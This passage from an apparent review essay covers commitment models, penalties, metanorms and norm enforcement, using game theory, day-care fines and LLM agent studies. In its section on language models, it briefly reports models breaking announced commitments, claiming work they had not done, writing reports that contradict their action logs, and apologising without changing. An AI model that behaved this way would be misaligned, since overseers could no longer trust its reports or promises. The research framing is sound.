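With a compensation of 1.5, anyone who had accepted would already do better by being honest, getting 3 from a proposer instead of the 2.5 a false accepter would get. But false accepters would still spread, because each proposer they cheated would lose 0.5. In a population split evenly between the two, false accepters would average 1.25 and proposers 1. The compensation therefore has to both deter accepters from cheating and leave proposers well enough off that they go on proposing.

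Even when both conditions hold, cooperation isn't permanent. Unconditional cooperators do better than proposers because they don't give up any payoff to arrange agreements. If they become common, defectors exploit them, and proposers then have to displace the defectors again. Han and colleagues found that proposers are still in the majority most of the time if arranging agreements doesn't reduce their payoff too much.

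### Why raising the penalty soon stops helping

Han and colleagues also found that increasing the compensation δ beyond its threshold makes almost no difference. Once false accepters are losing, the remaining threat to proposers comes from conditional accepters, who keep every agreement and so never pay compensation. If arranging an agreement cost 2.5 instead of 1, proposers in a population split evenly between the two would average about 1.1 and conditional accepters 1.5. The accepters would take over even if the compensation were a thousand, and with nobody left to propose agreements, they would all defect.

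Cutting or sharing the arrangement cost, ε, helps. If proposers insist that partners pay half, and refuse to play with those who won't, the model's limit on ε rises from 2(*b* − *c*)/3 to 2(*b* − *c*), which is 6 in the example. At that limit, each agent pays 3 for an agreement worth 3 to it.

A large penalty is useful if the proposer can't always collect it, because the average amount collected must be above 1.75. If the proposer collects only half the time, δ must be above 3.5.

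An agent could instead skip the agreement and punish anyone who defects. In Han and Lenaerts' version, the punisher loses ε and the defector loses δ. This requires δ to exceed ε + 2*c*, which is 3 in the example, because the punisher isn't compensated for the help it gave. But punishment also reaches agents who refuse agreements or wait for others to pay for them, so a strategy that sometimes proposes agreements and sometimes punishes can beat either one alone, especially when agreements are costly. Punishment assumes that some agent will bear its cost, which is the problem that metanorms address.

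In these models, proposers pay only if the partner accepts. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (2017), Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues also studied proposers who must pay before they know whether the partner will accept. They let strategies coexist and found that proposers and conditional accepters often settle into a stable mixture. With the numbers above, their formulas give a proposer share of 80% if proposers pay only after acceptance and about 67% if they pay in advance.

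When proposers paid in advance, refusers took over the population unless it included the conditional accepters. The accepters probably help because they earn the same as refusers while nobody proposes, so their numbers can grow by chance until a new proposer finds enough partners.

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* points out that a high arrangement cost does less damage when one agreement covers many rounds. In the example, an arrangement cost of 2.5 is too high for a single round, but over ten rounds it is only 0.25 per round. A locker-room agreement that a team uses all season may therefore be worth making even if it takes hours to negotiate.

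### When an agreement is not worth making

The wingers' problem has two outcomes that everyone would agree to, while the prisoner's dilemma has only one. If one wing offered more chances to score, each winger would want the other to take the worse wing. In *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020) study this kind of problem with two firms that each choose between a high-benefit and a low-benefit technology. If both choose the same one, they compete, and each keeps only a share of the benefit.

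Their main example has benefits of 6 and 2, and either technology costs 1. A firm that is alone in its choice therefore earns 5 from the better technology or 1 from the worse one. The firms can agree to choose differently, with the one that gets the better technology compensating the other so that they end up equal. If the agreement costs 1 to arrange, each earns 2.5. Whether this is an improvement depends on how fierce the competition would have been:

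| Share of the benefit each keeps if both choose the better technology | Each earns without an agreement, if both choose it | Each earns under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| **50%** | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| **70%** | 3.2 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the agreement makes both firms worse off because the market has room for both to use the better technology. They would earn only 3 each even if the agreement cost nothing to arrange. The break-even share in the model is about 66% when the arrangement cost is 0.1, 58% when it is 1 and 50% when it is 2. In Ogbo and colleagues' simulations, proposers were common below these values, but above them, other strategies replaced proposers. Well above these values, being able to make agreements did not raise average earnings and sometimes lowered them, most clearly when agents were slow to copy more successful ones.

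The model also includes groups of five firms. If all five could use the better technology without competing, agents that never proposed agreements dominated, and proposing one was a waste. Agreements were most successful when the group needed a mixture of choices, as a soccer team needs players in different roles.

The penalty for a breach can also be smaller here than in the prisoner's dilemma. A firm that agrees to take one technology and then takes the other usually ends up competing with its partner, so it has little to gain. In the model, the compensation for breaking the agreement needs to be only 0.25 in the row for 50% and zero in the row for 30%.

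An agreement may also be unnecessary when an agent can tell what its partner will do. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) describes agents that first predict whether a partner will cooperate and propose an agreement only if they are unsure. This strategy did better than always proposing one, especially when agreements were expensive or compensation was hard to enforce. However, free-riders outcompeted agents that trusted unreliable predictions. People have another reason not to ask for a promise, since asking can suggest distrust.

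### Participation as well as compliance

In the models described so far, the penalty for breaking an agreement goes to the victim. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, considers an institution that can spend a fixed budget per agent on punishing agents that break agreements or rewarding those that keep them. Two agents that cooperate earn 1 each, and two that defect earn 0. If only one defects, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Agents that join an agreement share its cost, ε.

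The budget must exceed 1 per agent, because an agent gains 1 by breaking an agreement. With a larger budget, punishment and reward have very different effects on agents that refuse to join. Two agents that join and comply earn 1 − ε/2 each, while refusers earn 0, so joining is worthwhile only if ε is below 2. Increasing the punishment doesn't change this limit, because the institution can't punish a refuser for breaking an agreement it never made. A reward of 2 for each agent that complies raises the limit to 6.

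Han then set aside part of the budget to reward agents for joining, whether or not they later complied. This usually increased cooperation, even though it left less money for enforcement. The improvement was greater when the rest of the budget went on punishment, and the best share to set aside rose with the cost of joining. If the share was too large, false accepters took over, because they could collect the reward for joining and lose little by defecting. When both the budget and the cost of joining were small, spending the whole budget on enforcement worked better.

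The comparison assumes that a reward and a punishment of the same size cost the institution the same. But when most agents comply, rewarding them all becomes expensive, while punishment is rarely needed. A designer might therefore still prefer punishment when agents already keep most of their agreements.

What agents are rewarded for also matters. In Song and Han's (2025) *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, agents can leave after committing, without the penalty that a leveled commitment contract would impose. This made them slightly more willing to commit, but hardly any cooperated once commitments had any cost. Most left and took the safe payoff.

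Song and Han compared two rules for rewarding agents that had committed to an agreement. The strict rule rewarded only those that cooperated, while the flexible rule also rewarded those that left without defecting. The strict rule produced more cooperation, because under the flexible one some agents committed, collected the reward and left. But when leaving was valuable and the budget was small, the flexible rule could make the population better off overall. A team that counted only kept agreements would choose the strict rule even then.

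In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) applied Han's approach to the two firms. They conclude that rewards consistently lead to more coordination than punishments, but their results include exceptions. When the better technology was worth 3, rewards produced up to 31 percentage points more coordination, though punishments produced up to 11 points more for some ways of dividing the budget. When it was worth 6, punishments often produced slightly more coordination, by at most 7.5 points.

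In the market where the better technology was worth 6, a budget of 1 per agent produced little coordination however the institution divided it, and under rewards, moving money from compliance to participation made things worse. This is probably because a firm gains 2 by insisting on the better technology and then refusing to compensate its partner, which is more than the whole budget for one agent. In the market where the technology was worth 3, the same breach gains only 0.5. An institution therefore has money to spare for encouraging participation only after it has made compliance worthwhile.

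### When a penalty deters the honest or becomes a price

*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* sums up this line of research by saying that penalties must be high enough, but not too high. The basic model gives no reason for the upper limit because its honest agents never fail, but real agents can. Suppose an honest accepter fails one time in ten despite its best efforts, and its proposer always delivers. With the earlier numbers, the agreement is worth 3 − δ/10 to the accepter. A compensation δ of 2 reduces this to 2.8, and one of 30 reduces it to zero. If the compensation is above 30, the honest accepter should refuse the agreement, and so should any less reliable agent.

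A low penalty can backfire in a different way. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. They recorded late arrivals for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six centres charged 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child whenever a parent was more than ten minutes late, while the other four charged nothing.

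The number of late parents at the six centres rose over the following weeks and settled at almost twice its original level. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed high. Lateness hardly changed at the four centres that never had a fine.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the teachers, and the fine replaced it with a price that many were happy to pay. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which nobody's sense of duty changes. Parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared, for instance, that the centre would ask them to leave. The small fine showed them that the consequences were mild, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. The study counted late arrivals but did not measure what parents felt, so it can't separate the two explanations.

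In *Freakonomics* (2005), Levitt and Dubner object that the fine was too small. A parent who was late every day would have paid about $60 a month, roughly a sixth of the normal fee, which is cheap for babysitting. They ask what would have happened if the fine had been $100. The experiment tested only one amount, so it shows that a small penalty can be worse than none, but not whether a large one would have worked. It was also limited to a handful of centres in one city.

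Something similar happens in the commitment models, whose agents have no feelings. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues studied repeated games in which an agent that broke an agreement could pay for an apology and automatically receive forgiveness. If the apology cost less than roughly *c*, the cost of helping, agents that repeatedly accepted agreements, defected and apologised took over the population. If helping costs 1 and apologising costs 0.5, such an agent saves 0.5 each time it breaks an agreement.

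The two cases need different remedies. In the model, the problem is solved if apologising reduces an agent's payoff by more than helping does. If the usual explanation of the day-care result is right, adding a penalty to an agreement that agents were keeping out of obligation destroys that obligation, so the penalty must also be large enough to make up for the loss. A program that only maximises its score has no such obligation, so a small penalty might be useless but should not increase breaches. An increase is a greater risk with language models, which have learned from people's writing about both fines and duties.

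### Do penalties work on language models?

The breach rates in the previous section came mainly from agents that faced no penalty. Shi and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most departed from their assigned announcements in 54 to 68% of scenarios. The average rate differed by about one percentage point between groups of three and groups of five, so having more partners did not make the models more reliable.

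Some of these breaches helped the group, so a uniform penalty could do harm. It would discourage free-riding in the public goods game and the diner's dilemma, but in the volunteer's dilemma it could also discourage an agent from volunteering after announcing that it would not. A designer would do better to base the penalty on how much harm the breach causes.

A penalty can deter an agent from breaking a promise only if the agent connects the promise with what it is about to do. GPT-5.1 rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and most of the models that Shi and colleagues tested usually showed no sign of making this connection. Such an agent might need a reminder of its promise as much as it needs a penalty for breaking it.

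In Sajja and colleagues' tests of catering contracts, agents breached much less often when prompts forbade it or described future dealings with the same partner. This is the best evidence here that language models respond to the consequences of breaking a contract, but the researchers varied what the agents read, not the size of a penalty they actually had to pay.

Penalties might also fall on agents that had agreed to bad contracts. In one environment where prices and losses were hard to predict, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated a contract that would benefit both sides. The framework that Sajja and colleagues use allows for bad luck by treating a plan as compliant if it is likely enough to fulfil the contract. A rule that charges for every missed delivery, whatever the cause, would give agents that understood it a reason to avoid contracts in uncertain conditions.

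Some agents make promises they have no means of keeping. For example, an agent without any memory between conversations might promise to check on something next week. *Empty Commitments* (2026) varies the abilities that a language model's deployment gives it and measures whether the model correctly identifies which ones it has. Raising the penalty won't prevent this kind of breach, because the agent doesn't expect to break its promise. Telling the agent what it can do, or stopping it from making such promises, would help more.

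Breaches can also be hard to detect. *Empty Commitments* cites other studies from 2026 in which agents claimed to have completed work they hadn't, or wrote reports that differed from their action logs. An enforcer that relied on the agents' own reports would miss some of these breaches.

The commitment model suggests a more direct experiment. If help costs 1, a calculating accepter should keep an agreement whenever the enforced compensation for breaking it is above 1. An experimenter could offer language models the same agreement with a compensation of 0, 0.5, 2 or 30, and make some failures unavoidable. Refusals should be counted separately from breaches, because a penalty of 30 that mainly reduced the number of agreements would also leave few breaches and look more successful than it was. More breaches at 0.5 than at 0 would suggest that a small penalty works as a price for breaking the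 agreement, as it may have done in Haifa.

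## Who enforces an agreement once it has become a norm?

When an agent breaks a contract, its partner has a reason to pursue the breach because the partner collects the compensation. Anyone may object to a breach of a norm, but the objector usually loses something by doing so and receives no compensation. Suppose player 7 has left its wing and a reprimand would send it back, which would be worth 1 point to each of its ten teammates. The goalkeeper could shout, but would lose 2 points from the distraction. The team would gain 8 points overall, but the goalkeeper would end up 1 point worse off. Every teammate is in the same position, so each would prefer that another do the shouting, and perhaps nobody will.

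This is a second-order dilemma. The first dilemma is whether to keep to the norm, and the second is whether to help enforce it.

### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated both dilemmas in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Galan and Izquierdo (2005) later rebuilt his program and described it in detail in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. The program has 20 agents, each with two traits, boldness and vengefulness, that can take eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Whenever an agent can defect, the program draws a random probability *S* that any given agent will see the defection. The agent knows *S* and defects if its boldness is greater than *S*. Its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen.

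| Event | Effect on payoffs |
|---|---|
| **An agent defects** | It gains 3, and each of the other 19 loses 1 |
| **Another agent punishes it** | The defector loses 9, and the punisher loses 2 |

Each agent gets one chance to defect per round. After four rounds, the program creates a new generation. Agents that scored well above the average leave two copies of themselves, those that scored well below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change the copies' traits. The agents don't reason about norms, but traits that earn more points become more common.

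A defection gains one agent 3 points and takes 19 points in total from the others, so everyone does better if nobody defects. If all 20 agents defect at every opportunity and nobody punishes them, each loses 16 points per round.

Very little vengefulness is needed to prevent this. If the other agents' average vengefulness is *V*, a defector can expect 19 × *S* × *V* punishments of 9 points each. Defecting therefore loses points if

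171 × *S* × *V* > 3

| Chance that each agent sees the defection (*S*) | Vengefulness that makes defecting unprofitable (*V*) |
|---|---|
| **2%** | 88% |
| **10%** | 18% |
| **50%** | 3.5% |
| **90%** | 1.9% |

If a defection has an even chance of being seen, each witness needs to punish only about one in 28 of the defections it sees to make defecting unprofitable. This low rate is enough because 19 agents can each take 9 points from a defector that gained only 3.

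Vengefulness still declines, because agents lose points when they punish. If every agent has a boldness of 2/7, a fully vengeful agent sees and punishes about 0.8 defections per round, and loses about 6 points per generation by doing so. An agent that never punishes keeps those points and is just as well protected. Punishing also takes 9 points from the defector, but this lowers the average score of the punisher's 19 competitors by less than half a point, while the punisher loses 2. Agents that punish less therefore tend to leave more copies. Once average vengefulness has fallen to a few per cent, the boldest agents score highest and the norm collapses.

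Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes, but concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. They also showed that in the only stable state, everybody is fully bold and nobody is vengeful.

### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, which requires agents to punish anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it. In the soccer example, the defenders would reprimand the goalkeeper for failing to reprimand player 7. As before, the punishing agent loses 2 points and its target loses 9. An agent's vengefulness now applies to both kinds of punishment.

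A witness that ignores a defection still saves 2 points, but it now risks being punished itself. Each of the 18 agents other than the defector and the witness may notice, again with probability *S*, so the witness can expect to lose 18 × 9 × *S* × *V*, or 162 × *S* × *V*, points. If *S* is 50% and vengefulness averages only 10%, the expected loss is 8.1 points, much more than the 2 points it would lose by punishing the defector.

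The metanorm seemed to work. Boldness fell, vengefulness rose and the norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs, which again lasted 100 generations each. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

### Does the norm last?

Galan and Izquierdo ran this version 1,000 times as well. After 100 generations, the norm was in place in nearly every run, as Axelrod had found, but over hundreds of thousands of generations it usually collapsed.

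The norm fails because its success removes the pressure on agents to stay vengeful. When everyone is vengeful, agents defect only if they are very unlikely to be seen. Suppose they defect only when *S* is below 1%. A witness that ignores such a defection can expect to lose at most 1.62 points (162 × 0.01), less than the 2 points it saves by not punishing, so lenient agents start to do better than vengeful ones. If defections stop altogether, vengefulness no longer affects anyone's score and may fall by chance. In either case, the next bold agent may meet a population that no longer punishes.

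The original result also depended on details that Axelrod had little reason to think important. Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm collapsed much sooner with a lower mutation rate, or with other equally reasonable rules for deciding which agents reproduce. It also collapsed quickly when they cut the points lost in metapunishment, by both the punisher and the punished, to a tenth of their original values. They consider the smaller values more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at the colleagues who failed to complain. In Axelrod's version, an agent could in principle lose 3,078 points in a single round for failing to punish others.

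Another of their results bears on Lybäck's suggestion about the losses from breaking an agreement. When they raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm became *more* secure and held in almost all runs over 200,000 generations. A defector now gains 10 while each of the others loses 1, which puts it 11 points ahead of them before any punishment. If everyone sees it and punishes, it loses 171 and each punisher loses 2, so it falls behind by 169. Defecting is therefore worthwhile when *S* is below 11/169, or about 6.5%. With a gain of 3, the limit is 4/169, or about 2.4%. The extra defections are easier to see, so ignoring them is riskier and vengefulness stays high. Reducing the punishment for defectors had much the same effect.

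So a lower breach cost can help a norm last, because occasional violations keep agents used to enforcing it. But this only works if agents that punish defectors are equally willing to punish witnesses who let defectors off. Axelrod built that link into his agents by giving them a single trait for both. Without it, agents that kept to the norm but left enforcement to others would probably take over. The designer of a soccer team can't assume that a goalkeeper that scolds a winger for straying will also scold a defender for keeping quiet about it.

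### Withdrawing cooperation

Punishment takes fewer resources if it consists of refusing to deal with a violator. In 2006, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, in *Friends No More*, tested a form of ostracism for open networks such as Gnutella, a file-sharing system whose users could download files without offering any. They note that a central agent could police such a network only by following every interaction, which would overwhelm it if the network was large. Their method therefore relies on the agents themselves to enforce the norm.

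They simulated 100 agents that played a prisoner's dilemma over 1,000 rounds. An agent found a partner by asking a neighbour for its list of neighbours, then asking one of those, and so on along the network. The norm was to cooperate, and there were three types of agent:

- Violators always defected.
- Meek agents always cooperated and did nothing about violators.
- Enforcers also cooperated, but blocked any agent that had defected against them. They also reported the defection to the agents that had helped to connect the two players, and any enforcers among those then blocked the violator too.

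An enforcer would not play with violators it had blocked or help them find other partners. A violator whose neighbours had all blocked it could not reach anyone.

Agents suffered fewer violations when there were more enforcers. Enforcement worked best in tree-shaped networks, probably because a tree has only one path between any two agents and a single enforcer can block it. In the other networks, which had more paths between agents, enforcers protected meek agents better if they also left violators off the lists of neighbours they gave to others, but this made little difference in trees. When every agent except the violators was an enforcer, violations in the non-tree networks rose slightly, apparently because the violators could exploit only one another.

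Refusing to play with a known violator is in an enforcer's own interest, since cooperating with the violator earns it 0, while another partner might earn it 3. Passing on warnings mostly benefits others, but sending a message takes little effort. In the simulation, agents gave up nothing by blocking or gossiping, every agent's type was fixed, and no agent lied. The experiment therefore shows what enforcers can achieve, but not whether agents would choose to become enforcers. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had found enforcement less effective when enforcers have to give something up to do it.

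Ostracism would certainly hurt a soccer team, because if its players stopped passing to player 7, they would in effect be playing one short. Ostracism suits large populations, where a violator is easy to replace, better than small teams in which every member has a job.

Agents can also enforce a norm by withdrawing cooperation for a while and then resuming it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep their prices above the competitive level. If one program undercut the others, they punished it with a temporary price war. The sellers did this without an appointed enforcer. A price war reduced each seller's own profits too, but returning to high prices would earn it more later. The second-order dilemma is less severe when the same few agents keep meeting, because each gets a large share of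 the benefit of enforcement.

### Messages and hints

Most enforcement among people is a remark or a cold look, which is easier than a fight and also gives the offender information. An agent that only loses points has to work out why, but one that is reprimanded can be told the rule. In *Social Norms for Self-Policing Multi-agent Systems and Virtual Societies*, Villatoro Segura (2011) compared punishment alone with punishment plus a message about the norm. The combination increased cooperation more in experiments with people, and simulated agents that he had designed to recognise norms behaved similarly.

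Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, examined still milder signals in a simulated epidemic. Each of 100 agents decided at every step whether to stay at home or visit a park, a café or a vaccination clinic, and 30 were infected at the start. The norm was that people with symptoms should stay out of public places. Healthy agents could respond to a violation in several ways:

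- They could force the violator into quarantine.
- They could tell it what penalty it risked.
- They could show an emotion, which made the violator feel guilty.
- They could give a hint, such as acting coldly. This also caused guilt, and the violator took it as a sign of a possible penalty, with 30% of the weight of a real one.

Other agents in the same place could learn from what they saw. The researchers kept the total amount of communication the same in every society that had any. Where quarantine was the only response, its probability was 38%. In the others, the probability was 20% for quarantine and 18% for one of the softer signals. The table gives averages over 20 runs, once behaviour had settled:

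| Responses available | Infected agents staying at home | Agents vaccinated | Agents that died | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 61% | 82% | 41% | 0.19 |
| **Quarantine only** | 96% | 37% | 20% | 0.26 |
| **Quarantine and explicit messages** | 95% | 35% | 21% | 0.26 |
| **Quarantine and emotions** | 95% | 33% | 29% | 0.23 |
| **Quarantine and hints** | 99% | 94% | 2% | 0.31 |

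Tzeng and colleagues counted a norm as having emerged when more than 90% of agents followed it. By that test, staying at home when ill became a norm in all four societies with some form of enforcement. It emerged fastest in the society with hints, followed by the society with emotions. Agents in the society with hints were also the most successful at achieving their own goals, such as shopping or hiking, and almost never had to quarantine.

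Final compliance differed only slightly, however, at 99% against 95 or 96%. The much larger difference in deaths can't be due to compliance alone, because far more agents in the society with hints got vaccinated, which the norm did not require. Hints also combined two effects, immediate guilt and a warning about the future, while emotions had only the first and messages only the second. The advantage of hints may therefore come from this combination rather than from their subtlety.

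The main limitation for the question of who enforces is that the researchers set the probability of each response, so no agent had to decide whether a cold look was worth the effort. Soft signals reduce the second-order dilemma because they take little effort, but they work only on agents that care about them. Tzeng and colleagues modeled guilt by subtracting 0.5 from an agent's reward when it violated the norm.

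### Practising on pointless rules

An agent deciding whether to rely on a norm needs to know whether the group still enforces it, but may have little evidence of this if violations are rare. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue that apparently pointless rules can supply the evidence. They call a rule "silly" if following it doesn't directly benefit or harm anyone else, and "important" if it does. A dress code is silly in this sense, and a speed limit is important.

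Their example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they keep warm in smoke and decorate only with dark feathers. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man made much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others mocked him, and he was the only man who did not socialise with the rest of the village. The way they treated him shows that the arrow-making customs are norms and not just habits.

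Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents who met in pairs. In each encounter, an outsider might break a rule at the expense of one agent, the victim, while the other looked on. The outsider obeyed if the bystander was a punisher, an agent that punishes violations. When the rule was important, the victim gained 1 if the outsider obeyed and lost 1 if not. When the rule was silly, the victim's payoff was 0 either way. Belonging to the group was therefore worthwhile only if more than half of its members were punishers. The agents did not know the true share of punishers, but they revised their estimates after each encounter and could leave the group at any time.

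Suppose 60% of a group's members are punishers, and an agent with very little experience correctly estimates 60%. In one of the simulations, a single encounter with a non-punisher would lower that estimate to 40%, which suggests that the agent should leave a good group. The same encounter would lower the estimate of an agent with long experience only to about 59%. Silly rules give inexperienced agents more encounters to learn from, and the agents lose nothing if a violation of these rules goes unpunished.

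In the simulations, nine silly encounters for every important one made groups more resilient, provided that enforcing the rules placed little burden on members. About 75% of these groups survived until each agent had had 250 important encounters, and they kept about 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, so that members would have done better to leave, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, so the extra information was useful in both cases.

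If members already know how reliable their group is, silly rules are only a burden. In the model, punishers give up a small amount of payoff in every encounter to show that they are punishers. In a group with 60% punishers, an agent is the victim in half of the important encounters and gains 0.2 on average when it is, so an important encounter is worth 0.1 on average. If punishers give up 0.02 per encounter, they come out ahead when all rules are important. But with nine silly encounters for every important one, they give up 0.2 for every 0.1 they gain, and groups like this collapsed rapidly.

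Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, asked whether such rules also help agents that have to learn how to enforce rules. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, gathered berries of 24 colours on a grid. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, any berries it went on to eat were worth only 1 point each. This delay made it very hard to work out which colour was poisonous.

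The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos, the second had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and the third added a taboo on a harmless berry. When an agent broke a taboo, the other agents saw it change colour and could punish it with a beam. An agent that used the beam lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. If the target had broken a taboo, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

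Without taboos, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the taboo on the poisonous berry, they first learned to aim punishments at violators and later learned to avoid the berry, because they had no reason to obey until others could punish reliably. Adding the pointless taboo gave them more practice. They spent less time poisoned and, in the middle of training, earned more points as a group, even after subtracting the points lost to the extra punishments. This advantage in points was gone by the end of training.

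The second taboo also seemed to make punishment more accurate. Some populations with only the useful taboo went back to punishing innocent agents, which lost the group 55 points each time, while those with both taboos did not.

These experiments concern agents' skill at enforcing norms, not their willingness to do so. Axelrod's agents lose 2 points whenever they punish someone, but Köster and colleagues' agents gain 15 for punishing a violator, so they never face the second-order dilemma. They can also see who has broken a rule. For agents that are already willing to enforce norms, the results suggest a low-stakes form of training. For example, a soccer team could require its players to line up in a fixed order before kick-off and reprimand anyone out of place. A substitute would then learn whether its teammates enforce their rules before it had to depend on them in a match.

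### Enforcement among language models

Language models might enforce norms without the practice that Köster and colleagues' agents needed. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested this with a donor game. In each population, 12 agents running the same model decided how much to give one another over 12 rounds. Each agent wrote a strategy before the game. After the game, the better-performing half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

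Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those running GPT-4o, while populations running Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. The researchers then let agents spend resources to take away twice as much from another agent. Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources overall. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Each unit spent on punishment destroys three in total, so punishment benefits the group only if it changes later behaviour enough to make up for the loss.

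Cooperation among the Claude agents had already evolved without punishment, so punishment can't be what started it. In a donor game, agents can also respond to a selfish partner by giving it less, without giving up any resources of their own.

Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) gave language models a version of Axelrod's game in which strategies and judgements were expressed in ordinary language. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity*, the agents developed metanorms and punished those that failed to punish defectors. But when prompts made the agents very bold and very vengeful, two of ten runs ended with almost universal cheating, and other agents punished those that punished cheats. Horiguchi and colleagues explain that these other agents saw the punishment of cheats as "behavior that disrupted order".

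Axelrod's agents could not punish others for enforcing a norm, because his program let them punish only defectors and witnesses who let defectors off. Language models have to judge for themselves what counts as a violation, and a group that is used to cheating may decide that the enforcer is at fault. Punishment then protects whatever the group considers normal, whether or not it is good for the group.

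Both studies are from 2024, and companies have since replaced the models with much more capable ones. More capable models don't necessarily cooperate more. In a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 contributed far less to a public good than some simpler models.

Work from 2026 has focused on how to tell whether language models have norms of their own. *In Search of Machine Normativity* objects that in experiments like these, the researchers supply both the payoffs and the goal, for instance by telling agents to finish with as many units as possible. The results then follow largely from the payoffs and are weak evidence of what the agents would enforce in ordinary use. To test whether enforcement is sustaining a behaviour, the paper recommends removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

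Models may also be repeating norms they have read about. *Reading the Room* (2026) addresses this by using arbitrary rules, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for a different purpose. Its communities enforce 48 made-up norms, such as writing more than 400 words, without stating them in the model's prompt. A model that begins to comply must therefore have learned the norm from the community's reactions and not in training.

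Researchers also have to check what a reprimanded agent does next. *In Search of Machine Normativity* warns that language models may apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before. If player 7 were a language model, researchers would have to judge the goalkeeper's reprimands by how often the player left the wing afterwards.

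## When does conformity lower a team's performance?

A team that enforces its norms well will have fewer breaches but won't necessarily win more matches. In warning about norms, Lybäck assumes that too much conformity is harmful. This might be true for two main reasons.

Conformity can waste what the members of a team know. Suppose all eleven players judge which wing the opponents will attack, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and the team goes with the majority, it will be right about 92% of the time. If ten players copy the first, it will be right only 70% of the time. Team members can also make the same errors without copying each other. Eleven instances of one program may all misread the same feint, and a majority vote among them would then be little more accurate than the judgment of one.

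Conformity can also stop a team from finding something better if players copy each other too soon. Suppose the team's usual pass succeeds 50% of the time and a new one would succeed 60% of the time. A player tries the new pass twice and gives it up if both attempts fail. If the rest of the team follows that player's lead, there is a 16% chance that nobody uses the better pass again. If three players test it separately, the chance that all three give it up is only 0.4%. Once one of them has good evidence that the pass works, the others gain by copying it.

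Drawing on work by Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod, Lybäck writes that agents that imitate one another instead of exploring will quickly lose their variety of tactics and probably get stuck in inefficient behaviour. But he says imitation can quickly lead to lasting cooperation in the rare cases where cooperating is simple.

### How soon should agents copy one another?

The organisation theorist James March simulated this trade-off in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). In his model, members learn from an organisation's shared beliefs, which in turn shift towards the views of members who know more than the organisation does. When members adopted the shared beliefs quickly, the organisation soon had nobody left to learn from. Its beliefs ended up more accurate when members learned more slowly.

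In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) gave simulated agents a hard problem. Each agent copied a neighbour that had a better solution, and if none did, it tried small changes to its own. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but groups with fewer connections eventually found better solutions.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who must choose between two methods. If everyone sees every result, an unlucky early run can persuade the whole community to abandon the better method. Having fewer connections keeps both methods in use for longer, and so does starting with strong opinions. But a community with both features may take far too long to settle, so the diversity has to be temporary. (Lybäck uses "transient diversity" for something else, the idea that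 a team's diversity might swing back and forth like a weight on a spring. He calls this speculation and did not test it.)

Slow copying gives a team no advantage on an easy problem, where everyone would find the best solution anyway, or when the team needs a decent solution before the next match. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that Zollman's result holds only for a narrow range of difficult problems, such as choosing between two methods that are almost equally good. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, tested groups of people and found that better-connected groups did better, even on problems that should have favoured less connected ones.

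### What happens when agents want to fit in?

The agents in these models copy others because they expect to do better, but an agent under a norm may conform even when it expects to do worse. Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall (2021) simulated such agents in *On the effect of social norms on performance in teams*.

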